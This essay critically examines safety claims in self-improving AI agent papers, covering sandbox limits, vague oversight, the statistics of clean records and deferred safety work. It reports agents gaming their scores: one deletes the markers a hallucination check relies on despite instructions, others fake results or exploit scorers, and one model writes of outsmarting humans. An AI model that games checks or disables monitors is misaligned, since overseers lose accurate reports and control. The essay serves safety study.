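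A narrow task still makes trouble less likely, since an agent repairing a web framework has little reason to access anyone's email. This is less reassuring in Hyperagents, where the tasks include predicting which papers a conference will accept and training a simulated four-legged robot. None of these tasks is dangerous, but when a method is general-purpose, researchers have to show again for each new subject that the task's narrowness limits the risk.

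### Could the agents edit their own grader?

According to the Darwin Gödel Machine's ethics statement, self-improvement was "restricted to the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". An evaluation harness is the program that sets the tasks, runs the tests and computes the score. The wording is ambiguous, but read literally, it allows an agent to edit its own grader. If agents could do that, the rise in score from 20.0% to 50.0% would be little evidence that they had improved.

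The rest of the paper suggests otherwise. The methods section defines self-improvement as changing the agent's own code, and the written algorithm scores each new agent on tasks chosen at the start. The safety discussion also mentions only the agent's codebase. Zhang and colleagues probably meant that the agents changed their own code and ran inside the harness. The slip is easy to make, but a reader who wants to know where the boundary was would look in the ethics statement first.

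Hiding the scoring functions from a sandboxed agent may not prevent specification gaming, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend. In a side experiment on hallucination, the researchers hid these functions from the agents, but one agent still raised its score without leaving the sandbox, by removing markers from its own code that the scorer relied on.

*Hyperagents* is much clearer, with an appendix that lists what stays fixed: the scoring program, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. From this list, a reader can tell what an agent would have to break to cheat.

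The researchers lifted one restriction on the list for a single experiment, letting the newest agent's code decide which agents would become parents. The code initially chose at random. Test scores averaged 49.1% across two subjects, compared with 42.8% for random choice throughout and 53.2% for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. An agent with this power could favour its own descendants over better agents. The scoring program stayed fixed, so the worst likely outcome was a wasted run. Still, the researchers had given safety as a reason for keeping the rule fixed, and they don't explain in their account of the experiment why the exception was safe.

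The two systems also differ in how they handle hidden tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent does not see SWE-bench's private tests, but o1 sees them when it diagnoses a failure, so its suggestions could pass information about the answers to the agent. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could score well by storing solutions in its code, and say they checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. They also tested the best agent on a different benchmark, Polyglot, where stored SWE-bench answers could not raise its score. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

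Hyperagents keeps its final test tasks away from the agents altogether. This matters because scores on tasks used during the search can overstate an agent's ability. When the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine ran on Polyglot, its best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Part of that gap comes from choosing the agent that did best on a small sample, which inflates the winning score even without cheating.

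In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues add that withholding the tests "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". An agent can still find a trick that raises its score on the training tasks, and the system will then favour that agent as a parent. The admission is short, but readers can see from it what the safeguard does not cover. Few of the other containment claims include a similar admission.

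### Who did the overseeing?

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox by four functions: isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. By this definition, a container that nobody watches or can stop is only part of a sandbox. Both systems are isolated and keep extensive records, and automatic timeouts provide some intervention. For monitoring and any other intervention, the reader has to rely on the claim of "human oversight".

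That phrase could describe at least three arrangements. A person might approve every code change before it runs, watch the experiment live with the power to stop it, or read the records afterwards. Approval could prevent a destructive edit, while live monitoring could limit the damage. Reading the records afterwards can't restore a deleted file, but it can keep a flawed agent or a false result from being published.

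Humans do not seem to have approved every change in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a passage on future work, Zhang and colleagues write that the system evaluates proposed changes "without any human intervention". In their discussion of costs, they present autonomy as an advantage over agents that companies pay experts to build. This doesn't contradict the abstract, because people can oversee a process without taking part in it.

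The researchers report inspecting logs and code changes by hand, so they clearly read some of the records. They also say they actively monitored performance and code changes, which suggests that somebody was following the run as it happened. They don't say who this was, how often they looked or what would have made them stop the run. Presumably anyone with access to the server could have ended the experiment, but that helps only if the person notices a problem in time.

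The experiment was small enough to make serious oversight plausible. It produced eighty new agents in two weeks, or about six a day, and one person could read that many code changes. But nobody is likely to have closely read all the logs, which cover roughly 3,000 task attempts, since about half the agents attempted at least 60 tasks and the rest attempted ten. A sentence such as "One of us read each day's code changes and a sample of the logs, and could stop the run" would have been far more informative than "human oversight".

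In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say they maintained oversight throughout all experiments, but there was a lot to oversee. The main comparison alone ran five methods five times each for 100 rounds, which gives 2,500 opportunities to create a new agent. They also discuss the possibility that such systems will change faster than people can check them.

In one of the files they reproduce, an agent noted at 1:03 a.m. on 7 January 2026 that recent changes had made it far too lenient as a paper reviewer. At 1:06 a.m. it noted that it had corrected its reviewing instructions. The computer's clock may have been set to another time zone, so the hour doesn't prove that the researchers were asleep. But three minutes is very little time for a person to intervene between the diagnosis and the change.

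The claim about records is the best supported of the containment claims, because outsiders can check it. Zhang and colleagues have released prompts, commands, outputs, code changes and failures, so a sceptic could search them for commands that tried to reach a blocked address or a file outside the workspace. That would provide some of the evidence about the container that the safety discussion lacks. But the search would miss anything that bypassed the logging, because a record of an agent's commands doesn't show everything that left the machine.

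### Why use a sandbox at all?

A sandbox is still worth using despite these gaps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, notes that a sandbox also makes failures easier to diagnose and undo. Some coding agents start each task with a fresh copy of the files so that one task cannot contaminate the next. For a self-improving agent, this protects the results as well as the server, because if anything left behind by one agent could affect the next agent's test, the researchers would not know which edit had caused an improvement.

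A sandbox also does not depend on the model behaving well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots. It concludes that progress in agent safety will require sandboxing, ways to identify agents, safety work on whole systems, and tests designed for agents. A container with no network connection blocks outgoing messages whether the agent meant well, misunderstood its task or followed a malicious instruction.

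The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to want such a barrier, though its point is about testing before release. Models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If developers can rely less on behavioural tests, they need containment that works regardless of behaviour even more. Good conduct inside a sandbox is also weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the sandbox may act differently elsewhere.

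A sandbox also has to be strong enough to contain the model inside it. In 2026, agents that leading AI companies were testing reached the systems of real organisations, as in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran mainly on a much less capable model, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An ordinary container was probably enough for them, but it would need to be tested again with a current model.

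### What happens outside the experiment

A sufficiently detailed description of a sandbox can support the claim that the agents' side effects stayed within certain limits during the experiment. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, that claim is believable, though the researchers could have supported it better. But it covers only these runs, with these models and settings. *AI Sandboxes* sets out what different kinds of sandbox can and cannot show, and it includes "deployment-safety assurance" among the things they cannot show.

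The limit first matters when an agent is published. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent then solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same new model. The researchers fairly present this as a sign that the improvements are general. It also means that anyone who downloads the agent can combine it with a newer model and get a system more capable than any the experiment produced, and the original sandbox provides no evidence about how that system will behave.

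The same applies to the improvement procedures in *Hyperagents*, which carried over from reviewing papers to grading mathematics. Sandboxing the original runs does not restrict how the procedures are used later. Since they work on new subjects, they will probably work on some that their designers would not have chosen. A company could also run them where their edits affect real customers.

The Hyperagents code comes with a warning, reproduced on a Mintlify documentation page, that the generated code is untrusted and "may still behave destructively" because of limits in the model's capability or alignment, even though overt malice is highly unlikely. The warning is more direct about the harm than the paper's safety discussion. It is addressed to people who run the system on their own computers, where any protection depends on how they set it up.

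A small sandbox test is also weak evidence that a larger run would be safe. Suppose one agent in 10,000 stumbles on a way out of its container. A run with 80 agents would have less than a 1% chance of an escape, and the researchers could truthfully report that the sandbox held. A company that generated 100,000 agents in the same kind of container would almost certainly see at least one escape.

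## What does "we saw no harmful behaviour" establish?

After listing their precautions, including a sandbox, Zhang and colleagues write that they "have found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated. This is more reassuring the more thoroughly they looked, but their safety discussion doesn't give the number of agents or logs they examined. An appendix to the paper describes an agent that disabled a check on its own behaviour and got a perfect score for it.

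### The agent with a perfect score

The appendix covers a side experiment on one kind of hallucination. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record of earlier work in its context, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one example, the model reported that six tests of a database tool had all passed, though it had run none of them. It also explained why a total running time of 0.001 seconds was expected.

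Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could evolve agents that didn't hallucinate tool use. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored each agent on three repair tasks. On each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no hallucinated tool use, and a second if it also used a tool in every call to the model. To catch hallucinations, they had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a hidden checking program would find them.

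Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the model's text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached the full 2.0 after only two edits to the original code. Its second edit removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checking program then had no markers to detect, but the hallucinations remained.

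The perfect score was a report of no bad behaviour, and it was wrong because the agent had broken the detector. The researchers evidently read the code change, since they reprint it, but they don't say what made them look. A perfect score after two edits would make many people suspicious. They add that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking program, so agent 114 was probably not the only case. They don't say how many cases there were when agents could see the program or when they couldn't.

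### Was that harmful?

Whether the appendix contradicts the safety discussion depends on what "harmful" means. If it means damage to people, data or machines, the two are compatible, because Agent 114 damaged nothing outside the experiment. The change need not have been malicious either. A comment in the agent's new code describes it as replacing text markers with a structured format. It could have been a clumsy cleanup that the system then favoured because it happened to score well.

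On a broader reading, the statements conflict. The agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, and its edit disabled a check meant to catch false reports. If a coding tool that people rely on falsely reported that the tests passed, broken software could go into use. Agent 114 is a small example of the behaviour "misaligned with human intentions" that the researchers warn about one paragraph before their reassurance.

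They probably intended the narrow reading, and may have had only the main experiments in mind. They also disclosed the incident, which they could have left out. But the safety discussion mentions the appendix only as an early attempt to use self-improvement for safety. A reader who stops there learns about the possible benefit but misses the paper's best evidence of the risk.

Elsewhere in the appendices, Zhang and colleagues go further and say they are confident their work "was never unsafe". Seeing no harm isn't enough to support that, just as getting home without an accident doesn't show that someone drove safely. The sandbox and the model's limited abilities are better reasons for their confidence. A more informative version of the original sentence would be: "One agent disabled our hallucination check despite an instruction not to. We read every code change from the main runs and found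 no attempt to reach files outside the workspace." The second sentence is invented, and they could write it only if they had read every change and found no such attempt.

### What to count, and how to look for it

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing medical studies, advises reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. A reader of an AI paper also has to ask what the researchers counted as harmful, because "harmful" has no standard meaning when applied to a coding agent's behaviour.

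Changing the definition of harm can change the result even if the system stays the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a mathematical paper on tests that try to provoke harmful output, explains that the scoring rule determines what counts as harmful output and therefore how often it is found. A judge who also flags borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm in the same model. By the same logic, the hallucination experiment has no harmful agents if only damage counts, but at least one if disabling a check counts.

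*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) shows that a usable definition of harmful behaviour can be simple. STOP is an earlier system in which a language model improves a program that improves other programs. To measure how often the model wrote code that avoided the sandbox, the researchers searched the generated code for two pieces of text, one that turned the sandbox off and one that ran arbitrary code. They counted any program that contained either, without running any of the programs. In one example they reprint, GPT-4 proposed ranking candidate solutions outside the sandbox and then running the best ones inside it. A harmful candidate could have deleted files during the ranking.

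This crude search would miss a way around the sandbox that used other words, and it would flag a harmless program that happened to contain either piece of text. But anyone can repeat it, and a result of zero would mean that none of the programs contained either piece of text. "No evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" has no definite meaning until the researchers say what they searched for and where.

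### Three divided by the number of runs

Suppose the researchers have defined the event, looked properly and found nothing in *n* runs. If each run has the same chance *p* of an incident, and the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

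The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading about operations without complications. They credited it to Hanley and limited it to samples of more than 30.

With 104 clean runs, the bound is 3/104, or about 2.9%. A system that misbehaved in one run out of 35 would have roughly a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 104 runs, yet over 10,000 runs it could be expected to misbehave nearly 290 times. The researchers would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one in 1,000. If Zhang and colleagues had thoroughly checked all 80 agents from their main experiment and found nothing, the bound would be just under 4%, provided the agents were independent.

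The 2.9% figure is an upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour, and it is easy to misread as an estimate. Dividing incidents by runs gives an estimate of zero, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites reliability research as finding inadequate for cautious decisions. But 2.9% isn't the most likely rate either. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in drug trials, and the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, five clean runs of a pocket calculator would give an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate, though nobody would expect it to fail that often.

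The calculator looks safe because people already know a lot about calculators. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge explicitly in the calculation and warns that a deliberately pessimistic bound can mislead later decisions. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, a reader may reasonably think that a 2024 model repairing Python code was unlikely to attack anything. That belief rests mainly on knowledge of the model and the task, with a little added support from the clean record.

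The 104 clean runs are almost no evidence about harms as rare as a one-in-10,000 sandbox escape, because they would almost certainly have been clean whether or not the agent was safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* has a theorem showing that, given a limit on the number of roughly independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

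### Runs that resemble each other

The arithmetic also assumes that the result of one run doesn't help predict the next. Repeated runs of one language model are rarely independent in this way, because they share the model's tendencies and weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used only three tasks in the hallucination experiment because an agent that hallucinates in one task will probably do so in others. That saved money, but by the same reasoning, three tasks without hallucinations are much weaker evidence than three independent trials would be.

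Self-improving agents are even more alike, since each one inherits code from its parent. If an early agent develops a harmful behaviour that appears only when the disk is full, its descendants may all inherit it, and none will show it while the disk has space. More runs under the same conditions would not reveal the behaviour, so researchers would learn more from a few runs with a full disk, a different model or a different set of tasks.

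The red-team paper considers a harder case, in which a model works out that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the test. Researchers then see only that strategy in every further trial, so there is a limit to what they can learn about the model's safety, however many trials they run.

If a reviewer notices only a share *d* of the incidents, the upper bound rises to about 3/(*d* × *n*). The university researchers' exercise with ten planted flaws would give a rough value for *d*. If nobody looks, *d* is zero and there is no upper bound. The table applies this formula to 104 runs without a recorded incident.

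| What is true of the 104 runs | Upper bound on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, and the reviewer notices every incident | 2.9% |
| Independent, and the reviewer notices seven in ten | 4.1% |
| Independent, and the reviewer notices one in ten | 29% |
| Grouped in 27 sessions, with identical conduct within each session | 11% |
| Nobody looks for incidents | None |

### The Infinity Machine's incident record

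The figures of 104 runs and 27 sessions come from *Infinity Machine*, a preprint that the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan published in October 2026. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, so readers depend more on Ganesan's account than they would on a larger team's. But his account is much more specific than a general statement that nothing bad happened.

In this system, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 work for up to an hour each on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller quantum circuit. A fixed program called the kernel hands out the tasks and scores the answers. In the safety section, Ganesan ties each control to a failure. The kernel scores answers in a separate sandbox and ignores an agent's account of what it ran, so an agent would gain nothing by falsely reporting that tests passed. A spending cap ends a run once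 it has used its allowance. Ganesan added it after one agent spent $7.15 in 40 minutes and helped push a session with a $10 budget to $13.88.

Ganesan then reports four incidents of specification gaming. In one, agents were asked to find the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. They got down to five parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), then in the next session claimed to have reached one by rewriting the other four as constants in the program. In another, an agent working on quantum error correction submitted a failed attempt at a larger error-correcting code because a generous partial-credit formula ranked it above a smaller one that worked.

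The other two incidents happened in a search for undiscovered planets. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly. Agents claimed dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. After Ganesan tightened the scoring, an agent noted that some kinds of event still had no limit on credit, and submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs.

In two of the four incidents, agents described the trick in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan concludes that reading agents' notebooks is an easy way to detect gaming. That is true for agents that write down what they are doing, but a researcher who relied on this method alone would miss an agent that didn't report its shortcut or didn't identify it as a problem.

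For the planet search, Ganesan also tested the detector. The final scoring program accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and none of 80 random fakes. By the rule of three, it would wrongly accept at most about 4% of such fakes. This clean result is backed by a definition, a method and a count. It is weaker evidence about fakes that an agent designs to get through, and the earlier scoring programs had failed against agents looking for loopholes.

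### What the table of 104 runs counts

Ganesan also sorts all 104 runs from the first fourteen problems by outcome. The agent improved on its starting solution in 39 runs, matched it in 58, did worse in two, and produced nothing valid in five. Three of the 39 improvements came from outright gaming, and another five from planet searches scored by programs that later proved exploitable. Four incidents therefore affected up to eight runs, about a fifth of the apparent improvements.

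The table doesn't count attempts to escape the sandbox or read hidden test data. Ganesan reports seeing none, but adds that nobody systematically searched the traces (the records of what the agents did) for them, whereas the STOP researchers did search their generated code. The result is therefore "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate". A reader who divided three by 104 and concluded that at most 2.9% of runs involved an escape attempt would be claiming more than Ganesan does. The last row of the table above fits this result most closely, although Ganesan read enough of the notebooks that a flagrant attempt might have stood out.

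The count also leaves out three runs that a crash or a closed window ended before the kernel could score them. There is no sign of a more serious cause. But researchers who want to claim a low incident rate have to account for missing runs, because a run that goes badly wrong may also leave no record.

### A score that pointed the wrong way

Ganesan later let the system choose its own problems and write its own scoring programs, with automated checks replacing human approval. The kernel tested each scoring program on examples with known answers, and a separate agent tried to fool it with invalid solutions. Another agent rechecked the final result without seeing the scoring program. In the first of three runs, these checks caught an out-of-date record that would have made a known solution look like a discovery.

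In the second run, the checks missed a scoring error. The task was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known design used 180. The agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order. As a result, a worse design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the best known design scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel had tested whether the scoring program counted comparisons correctly, but not whether a lower count earned a higher score. The auditing agent assumed the range was in the correct order. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two figures disagreed but did not find out why.

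No agent submitted a worse design, so the mistake did no damage. If one had found a design with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, and caught it before any agent started work.

During the audit, the kernel rejected all 23 invalid solutions that the attacking agent devised, but none of them tested the direction of the score. The rule of three can't bound the failure rate here, because the attempts were one agent's ideas about what might go wrong, not a random sample of possible faults.

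### Controls that nothing has tested yet

Some of the *Infinity Machine* assurances have the same weakness as an untested sandbox. The kernel is supposed to reject any self-edit that changes even a single byte of its own files. In the session Ganesan reports, the agent that proposes self-edits did not run, and in an earlier trial it proposed no change. The only candidate was four pieces of advice the system had drawn from its own past runs. The kernel rejected them because they doubled the cost of the work, so the session tested the cost limit but not the protection of the kernel's files. Submitting an edit that changes one byte of a kernel file would quickly test that protection.

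Similarly, the rule that sends suspiciously large improvements to a human did not apply to the candidate, whose gain of 0.017 was below the 0.3 threshold. The safety section also describes no deliberate attempt to break out of the sandbox. When Ganesan published the preprint, the files from the three runs without human approval were not yet public, so outsiders could not search those traces.

Even a working version of this gate would judge self-edits mostly by performance and cost. Its five test tasks are ordinary programming exercises, such as reading a spreadsheet file and packing items into bins. They would probably not reveal an edit that deleted a warning about risky commands from the agent's instructions. Adding tests for harm would help, but *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found that observed harm can be low even when backup safeguards have been lost, because the remaining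 safeguards still block the harm during the test.

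## What is "more work is needed" worth?

Researchers who have not tested for a harm often write that someone should test for it. This is usually true, but it is useful to readers only if they can find out later whether anyone did.

Suppose the four university researchers end their paper with "Future work should explore the safety of self-improving agents." No one could show that they had broken this commitment, because it mentions no particular harm, deadline or person responsible. They could instead write: "Our escape tests cover only the current language model. Before we switch to a stronger one, we will run them again and post the results with the code." Now the reader knows the risk (an agent getting out of its container), the trigger (the switch), the work and who will do it. If the tools later run on a stronger model and the researchers have posted no results, they have broken their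 word.

The trigger matters most, because without one the work can never be overdue. Even a precise deferral reduces risk only if somebody finishes the work before the danger arrives.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper contains both kinds. In its ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues promise that their code release will omit any component that grants elevated system access and will include sandboxing by default. People could argue about what counts as elevated access, but anyone who installs the program can check whether the sandbox is on.

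### "Scaled up versions of it could be"

The paper's Appendix I, a single paragraph on broader safety questions, is much harder to check. Zhang and colleagues call for "much more research into and discussion regarding AI safety", including a society-wide discussion of what counts as safe AI. They say the work "was never unsafe" but warn that "scaled up versions of it could be". They also think there are good arguments both that such systems will do tremendous good and that they will do tremendous harm.

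*Hyperagents* doesn't say at what scale the danger would begin, or what it means by scale. It could be the number of rounds, the strength of the language model, or how much of itself the system may change. More rounds alone might not add much, since the paper reports that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks stayed the same.

A stronger model seems a more likely source of danger. In the main safety discussion, the researchers attribute the safety of their experiments partly to "the current limitations of frontier FMs" (foundation models, the large general-purpose models that power the agents). This is a trigger of sorts, but nobody could tell when it had been reached. The researchers had already taken a step toward it, though surely a small one, when they moved their best agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its score rose.

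Zhang and colleagues also imagine agents that could change more of themselves by rewriting their own training scripts, which would update the language model. They left this out because it would be expensive and complicated, and they call it an "exciting future direction". This was a natural place for a trigger, such as a test that the system must pass before anyone lets it retrain its model. In the conclusion, they say only that self-improving AI holds immense promise if people handle the safety concerns carefully.

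The two halves of the appendix are also hard to reconcile. If what counts as safe AI is still an open question, readers need to know which definition the researchers used when they decided their work was never unsafe.

### The part that agents cannot change

The main safety discussion contains a more concrete idea, in brackets. Zhang and colleagues suggest building in Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, but they recognize that a self-modifying system might not keep those principles. One option "worth exploring", they write, is an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it. They don't commit to this, but it is specific enough that a reader can look for it in later work.

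*Hyperagents* is the obvious place to look, since Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both papers. The agents in that system cannot edit the evaluator or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. But the evaluator only grades their work on the tasks and doesn't check whether an agent has dropped a principle or tried something dangerous. None of the components the paper lists as fixed can stop the whole run because of an agent's behavior.

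The fixed evaluator also doesn't seem to have come from the earlier suggestion. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents already couldn't modify the program that keeps the archive and picks parents, and Zhang and colleagues gave their limited computing budget as the reason. The design was much the same in the later paper, but safety had become one of the reasons given for it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also treat the fixed parts as a limitation. They write that keeping these parts fixed improves stability and safety but "limits full self-modifiability", and they see promise in letting agents change them, including the evaluation process. In an appendix, they propose that the system could gradually take control of more of itself, "down to its execution environment and eventually its hardware". The execution environment includes the sandbox. In the paper's last sentence, they add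 the condition that people first work out "sufficient safety considerations", without saying what would be sufficient.

The researchers have already tried this in a preliminary experiment where agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with versions of a well-known formula that gives a bonus to options tried less often. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recent work, and some explored more widely when progress stalled.

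| Left for later in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper | Status in *Hyperagents* |
|---|---|
| Improve agents outside coding | Done in three more subjects |
| Let agents change how the system picks parents | Preliminary experiment |
| Let the tasks evolve along with the agents | Still future work |
| Let the system retrain its own language model | Model still frozen |
| Include safety or transparency in the scoring | None of the four subjects has such a score |
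| Explore an unmodifiable part that can halt the rest | Fixed evaluator, but no power to halt the run |

Two of the four proposals for more capable systems moved forward, but neither of the two safety proposals got beyond what the earlier system already had. The sample is small and *Hyperagents* addresses a different question, so the table is weak evidence of how much the researchers care about safety. They may also be doing safety work elsewhere.

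The parent selection experiment shows how provisional a restriction can be, even when researchers justify it partly by safety, if they never say what test must come before lifting it. The experiment was not a serious lapse, though, since the evaluator stayed fixed.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that self-improving agents rely too heavily on fixed learning procedures designed by humans, which work less well as the agents improve or meet new kinds of task. They want agents to take over more of the planning and evaluation of their own learning, while still sharing some of it with people. They also warn that unsafe behaviour, misaligned values and reward hacking become more likely as agents develop on their own, and they call for oversight that evolves alongside the agents' abilities. That wording leaves open whether the oversight has to work before the agents get more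 control, which is the most useful detail.

### Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment"

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a different kind of self-improvement, in which training changes the language model itself. The model writes coding problems and tries to solve them, so training needs no problems written by people. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, and the model is rewarded both for solving problems and for writing challenging ones.

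The researchers report that a version of their method built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, "occasionally produces concerning chains of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). In their printed example, the model wrote of outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The researchers call this the "uh-oh moment" and say that it highlights "the need for future work on safety-aware training". The blogger korgano reproduces the passage in *Quick Cyber Thoughts* under the label "Safety alarms ringing".

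This is a better deferral than the one in Appendix I. The researchers report something that happened, say which model did it and print an example, so others know what to look for. But "occasionally" could mean one answer in 20 or one in 20,000. The researchers also don't say when the training method should exist or who should develop it. Readers can't fault them for leaving the work to others, because they never said they would do it.

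Four months later, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) took up part of the question by testing the safety of Absolute Zero models before and after self-training. The tests included SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 samples covering many kinds of harm, and RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious code. The comparison can show whether this kind of training makes a model less safe, which matters more than one strange paragraph. But the researchers used Qwen2.5 models, so the results don't show how often the Llama version produces such reasoning. The tests also only measure safety, whereas safety-aware training would have to change how the model learns.

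The design in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the language model stays fixed and the agent changes only by storing and reusing its past experience. In one test, agents first practise harmless household tasks in a simulator. The researchers then give them harmful instructions from a separate set and compare how often the attacks succeed before and after the practice.

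Zhang and colleagues could run a similar test. They worry that self-improvement might amplify misalignment from one generation to the next, and they have both the original agent and its best descendant. They could give both agents the 160 RedCode-Gen requests inside the sandbox and count how many each carries out. Even if each request cost as much as a SWE-bench task, about $6, the test would cost less than $2,000, compared with $22,000 for the main run. It would not settle whether a scaled-up version is safe, but if the descendant complied much more often, the researchers would have a specific reason to worry and to repeat the test before moving to a stronger model.

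### What a call for research costs

The researchers have a reasonable defence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues say they included the safety discussion "proactively", to raise awareness of where self-improving systems might lead. They also want people well beyond the field to help decide what counts as safe. If five researchers had announced an acceptable level of risk for everyone else, critics could fairly have questioned their right to do so. Promises about future work can also be hard to keep. Three *Hyperagents* authors did the work as interns at Meta, and an intern can't commit a company to next year's experiments.

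Still, a team can propose a technical trigger, such as a rule to repeat these tests before using a stronger model, without waiting for a public debate to settle what society should accept.

Clune makes a more personal case in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI, and says he has lost sleep over the dangers. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the risks. He also thinks somebody will build the technology whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among those working on it.

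Clune points to safety research that he and others at the company have already done, such as Rainbow Teaming, a method that automatically generates varied hostile prompts to find a model's weaknesses. This work shows that some researchers who call for safety research also do it. But these methods look for failures in advanced models generally, and neither paper's safety discussion mentions trying them on the agents it describes.

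His argument that other people will build larger versions anyway also makes the missing trigger look worse. If he is right, those people need to know what to test and when to stop, and the people who built the small version are well placed to tell them.

Some researchers think the field's whole attitude is wrong. Foom, an online magazine, interviewed David Scott Krueger of the University of Montreal before a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The organisers, who expected more than 500 people, said little about safety in their proposal or on their website. Krueger called the research "unconscionable" and said people were treating it like "some random, arcane math problem".

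The workshop's main contact, Mingchen Zhuge, who also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, told Foom that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer. But he considered the research early-stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. He added that safety research would be "very welcome and strongly self-motivated". This is another case of deferring safety work without specifying what would trigger it, since nobody has said how the field would know that the early stage was over. In fairness, Zhuge was answering a journalist's email, and workshops are for discussing work rather than planning it.

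A call for more research takes almost no effort to write and could appear in a careful paper or a careless one, so it is no evidence of how careful the authors were. It may still do some good if a reader takes up the problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* may be a response to such a call, though its authors may have chosen the topic for other reasons. Setting a trigger is a greater commitment, because the people who set it might one day have to stop and run a test, or explain why they didn't.

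Clune writes that his company will prioritise safety and "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. As a co-founder, he could say which test result would mean that more safety work was needed, and what the company would pause until it had done that work.

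## What counts as a safeguard when the risk begins at release?

A developer that gets a worrying test result can stop its own experiments, but it can't stop people from using copies of the model they have already downloaded. For some research, nearly all the danger comes from what people do with those copies, so precautions in the laboratory do little to reduce it.

A model that writes DNA, for example, outputs a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which cannot delete a file or infect anyone. Researchers could train the model in a locked room with no network connection, but that would make no difference to someone who later downloads its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

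A threat model for a release therefore has to describe who might misuse the work, what skills and equipment they have, and what the release adds to those. A published model might save a virologist with a good laboratory a few weeks, but it would give someone with no laboratory a sequence they cannot use.

The form of the release matters too. A paper passes on an idea, code saves others the work of implementing it, and weights save them the cost of training. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model through a website can later add a filter or close an account, but neither measure works on copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

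### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 is a genome language model, which learns to predict the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can write sequences as long as a small bacterial genome and estimate whether a mutation is harmful, for example in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The researchers released the weights, the training data and the code for training and running the model.

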